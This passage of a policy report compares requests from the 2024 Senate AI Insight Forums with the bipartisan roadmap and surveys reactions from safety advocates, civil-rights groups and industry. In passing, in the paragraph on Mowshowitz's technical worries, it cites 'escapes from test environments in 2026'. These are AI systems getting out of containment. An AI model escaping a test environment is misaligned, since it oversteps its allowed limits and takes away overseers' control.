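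The senators also asked committees to study whether the most advanced chips could carry built-in security mechanisms. The roadmap does not mention the registry of such chips that Bourgon had wanted. But he had also asked for studies, including one on keeping powerful chips in large data centers where governments could enforce rules on their use. A recommendation to investigate therefore fell only a little short of some of his requests.

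### Liability

Participants in the sixth forum had disagreed about who should pay when AI causes harm. Arnold (2023), in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, expected existing law to work well in some respects but warned that it could penalize the wrong people and leave victims without compensation. Daniel Castro, who directed the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy organization, argued in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* that online services should not be liable for using AI when nearly identical services without it were not.

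The senators did not choose between these views but asked committees to consider "whether there is a need" for new or clearer standards to hold developers, deployers and users accountable for harm. They did not mention Section 230, although Tegmark had asked Congress to make clear that the law does not protect companies from liability for what their AI systems generate.

### Requests and outcomes

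The table compares requests made at the forums with the text of the roadmap. "Adopted" means the senators supported the request or something close to it, sometimes only in general terms. "Softened to study" means they asked committees to examine whether or how to carry out the request. Chris Lewis, president of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, made the privacy request at the sixth forum.

| Request | Who asked | What the roadmap contains | Result |
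|---|---|---|---|
| Licenses for frontier developers | Bourgon, Tegmark | Nothing | Absent |
| Developers prove safety before release | Bengio, Russell, Tegmark | A framework for when to require tests before release | Softened to study |
| Alignment and safety research | Bengio, Tegmark | Legislation for research on risks from AI's capabilities; alignment not named | Adopted in general terms |
| Money for testing dangerous abilities | Bourgon, Tegmark | Funding for NIST and the AI Safety Institute | Adopted |
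| Registry of advanced chips | Bourgon | No registry, but a study of security mechanisms in chips | Absent |
| Money to enforce export controls on chips | Bourgon | Funding for staff and technology at the agency responsible | Adopted |
| International agreements | Bengio, Russell | Authority to pursue agreements with allies, for no stated purpose | Adopted in general terms |
| An international bar on smarter-than-human AI until it is safe | Bourgon | Nothing | Absent |
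| Liability for developers | Tegmark, Hewitt | A review of whether new or clearer standards are needed | Softened to study |
| Civil-rights audits | Johnson, Hewitt | Testing rules for high-risk uses "if necessary" | Softened to study |
| Comprehensive privacy law | Lewis | Explicit support | Adopted |
| Consulting workers about AI | Unions | Encouragement to consult unions and others | Adopted in general terms |
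| A duty to bargain with unions over AI | Castillo, Salaam | Nothing | Absent |
| Rules for uses of AI instead of models | Ng | Possible rules for high-risk uses, and others based on capabilities | Softened to study |
| More federal money for AI research | Participants in the innovation forum | The $32 billion target | Adopted |

The roadmap kept a fair share of the safety researchers' requests for money or research, but few of their requests for government power over companies. Nothing in it would let an official refuse permission to train a model, and it leaves out Bengio's proposal for an off-switch controlled by regulators.

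Labor and civil-rights groups also got only part of what they wanted. The senators supported retraining for workers and encouraged employers and developers to consult unions, but they did not suggest requiring employers to bargain over AI. They wrote that existing civil-rights and consumer laws must apply to AI, and that opaque systems may be unacceptable where the law requires an understanding of how a decision was made. They did not recommend the regular audits that Derrick Johnson of the NAACP had asked for.

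Neither fear of catastrophe nor concern about present harms therefore crowded out the other. Each group had one advantage over the other. People worried about discrimination could rely on laws that Congress had passed decades earlier, while no comparable law required developers to keep control of their systems. Catastrophic-risk participants held only about 3 percent of the forum seats, but the senators gave committees a fairly detailed list of questions about the dangers they had described.

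Industry did best, getting support for a large increase in spending, no proposal for a licensing agency, and repeated assurances that rules should allow innovation to continue. But Ng would have disliked rules based on a model's capabilities, and companies that sell their models abroad had reason to worry about export controls. Tegmark and Johnson also supported the increase in spending, if the summary of the October forum is accurate.

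### What a comparison of texts can show

A match between the roadmap and a request does not prove that the request caused the recommendation. Bourgon asked for more money to stop chip smuggling, and the senators recommended it. But the chip controls were partly aimed at China, and Schumer had been talking about Chinese competition all year, so he might have supported the money even if Bourgon had not asked for it. Similarly, the $32 billion figure was already in the commission's report when the forums discussed it.

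The absence of licensing from the roadmap does not show that all four senators opposed it. They wrote that their list was not exhaustive, and it covered only areas of consensus, so one senator's objection might have been enough to remove an idea. The written statements are also an incomplete record of what participants wanted, since someone could have made a request only aloud at a forum.

The working group's summary of the December forum gives a better clue to how it chose what to include. The senators wrote that participants "varied substantially" in how much they worried about catastrophic and existential risks, but mostly agreed on the need for more research and collaboration. The roadmap likewise supports research and makes no decision on the measures participants disagreed about. In the summary, the senators also described the goal as AI that aligns "with democratic values." Schumer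 had used that phrase in June 2023, although he had since used "alignment" in the researchers' sense.

### Reactions from people worried about catastrophe

The Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (June 17, 2024) called the roadmap a significant achievement in bipartisan consensus but found that it lacked urgency. Tegmark's organization was most concerned that the roadmap deferred to committees, when the senators had formed their group because no single committee covered AI. The institute feared that laws would come too late, especially with an election in November.

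It therefore supplied the kind of detail the senators had omitted. A model would need an independent audit and a license before release if it crossed any of several thresholds, such as 10^25 computing operations in training or 100 billion parameters. Using several measures would make it harder for a developer to avoid the rules by keeping one number low. A central authority could begin inside the Department of Energy or Commerce, which would avoid some of the delay of setting up a new agency. Committees could start this work without first agreeing on a definition of AGI.

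The Future of Life Institute also wanted strict liability for the most advanced systems, meaning that a developer would pay for harm even if it had taken reasonable care. American law already applies this rule to some uncommon activities that remain very dangerous despite precautions. The institute compared advanced AI to a nuclear power plant, where an accident is unlikely but could be extremely severe. Its evidence of this danger included warnings from experts and company executives, which a skeptical court might not accept as proof of a foreseeable harm. The institute also gave the senators too much credit when it wrote that they had emphasized the need to hold developers accountable, since they had asked committees whether new standards were needed to do so.

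Mowshowitz was more pleased. He thought the group disagreed about whether to take existential risk seriously, and had handled this by including many of the most important safety proposals in ordinary language, without naming the reason for them. In his view, the senators had asked good questions and left the answers to others. He wished they had written more boldly but found it hard "not to consider this a win."

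On technical matters, he worried that regulators would trust tests too much and that the senators seemed to assume a model becomes dangerous only when a company releases it. The escapes from test environments in 2026 suggest that he was right to question that assumption.

People who thought the danger exaggerated disagreed about whether the roadmap took it seriously. According to Mowshowitz, the economist Tyler Cowen, who had attended the October forum, cited the roadmap as a sign that the AI safety movement was fading. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, was happy that it neither mentioned existential risk by name nor called for a new agency. But Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center complained of provisions aimed at "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks," such as the export controls and the nuclear-style secrecy. The roadmap mostly omits the words Cowen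 and Thierer were looking for but includes the policies Mittelsteadt objected to, at least as subjects for study.

### Condemnation, praise and a shadow report

*US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected 20 responses to the roadmap and found those from civil society "almost uniformly negative." Several respondents had attended the forums. Damon Hewitt compared the roadmap to a treadmill, with "lots of energy expended, but little forward movement." Janet Haven called it a "warmed-over white paper" of things for Congress to consider or explore. Her complaint resembled the Future of Life Institute's, although the two wanted Congress to address different dangers first.

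Cody Venzke of the ACLU objected to the senators' acknowledgment that "some have concerns" about AI affecting groups unequally. Venzke pointed to well-documented errors in tenant-screening software, which fall hardest on Black and Latino people. The law professor Spencer Overton counted three uses of the word "bias" in the roadmap, two of them in the appendix. Mowshowitz made almost the same observation about the term that mattered most to people worried about extinction.

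Maya Wiley was milder, calling the roadmap a "first small step" and welcoming its attention to privacy and workers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian thought the senators had ignored repeated requests for broad research on AI's effects on society and had paid only "superficial lip service" to civil rights. The directors of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, argued that the forums had worked as a stalling tactic. The directors wanted companies to show that products were safe before releasing them, which was also Bengio's main request.

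The roadmap's $32 billion in proposed spending drew criticism from both left and right. Barry Lynn, director of the Open Markets Institute, said in *Senator Schumer’s New AI Roadmap Falls Short* that nothing guaranteed the money would not go to the corporations that already dominated AI. Lynn, whose organization campaigns against monopolies, wanted the government to use antimonopoly law to restructure those companies, and he advised Congress to ignore most of the recommendations. The Wall Street Journal's editorial board, as Mowshowitz reported, called the plan pork and asked why Washington should subsidize an industry in which private American investment was heading for $82 billion a year.

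Industry groups were happier. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said his company would help carry out the roadmap, Miller and Hendrix reported. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, praised it for containing no "AI scaremongering" and no call for a single federal agency. Omaar was glad that Congress was listening to people who wanted the United States to stay ahead. Venkatasubramanian found it telling that opponents of AI regulation were celebrating. The industry praise is fair evidence that these groups did not expect the roadmap to burden them soon, but it does not show that they wrote it.

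Five days after the roadmap, critics published an alternative, *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat*. Hendrix's *Reading the "Shadow Report" on US AI Policy* (2024) describes it as a collection of research and proposals from civil society and academia. EPIC (2024), a privacy organization that helped produce the report, said that it and 52 other organizations and advocates had released it. Friends of the Earth's copy (2024) lists 13 contributors, including AI Now, Color of Change and Open Markets, and none of the 13 is mainly concerned with extinction.

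The contributors disliked both the process and the result. They warned that lawmaking "that begins with industry in the driver's seat" would fail the public and could worsen the harm AI was already doing, as Axios (2024) reported. The Economic Security Project's *New Shadow Report Addresses Gaps in the Senate Roadmap for AI* (2024) described the senators' approach to regulation as "hands-off."

### What Congress did next

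Schumer replied that critics had misunderstood the roadmap's purpose. According to Lawfare, he said it was meant to inform committees, which he hoped would produce bipartisan bills that the Senate could pass before the end of 2024.

The Senate Rules Committee considered three bills on AI in elections the day the roadmap came out, and the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on privacy and AI that July. But that Congress ended in January 2025 without passing any general law on the safety of advanced AI or a comprehensive privacy law, which was the recommendation the senators had supported most clearly.

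The next Congress acted on one of the roadmap's narrower recommendations. In May 2025 the Take It Down Act made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Weeks later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, according to Project Liberty's *The 99-1 vote that saved state AI laws* (2025). The roadmap had made no recommendation on such a ban. The vote left states free to regulate AI where Congress had not.
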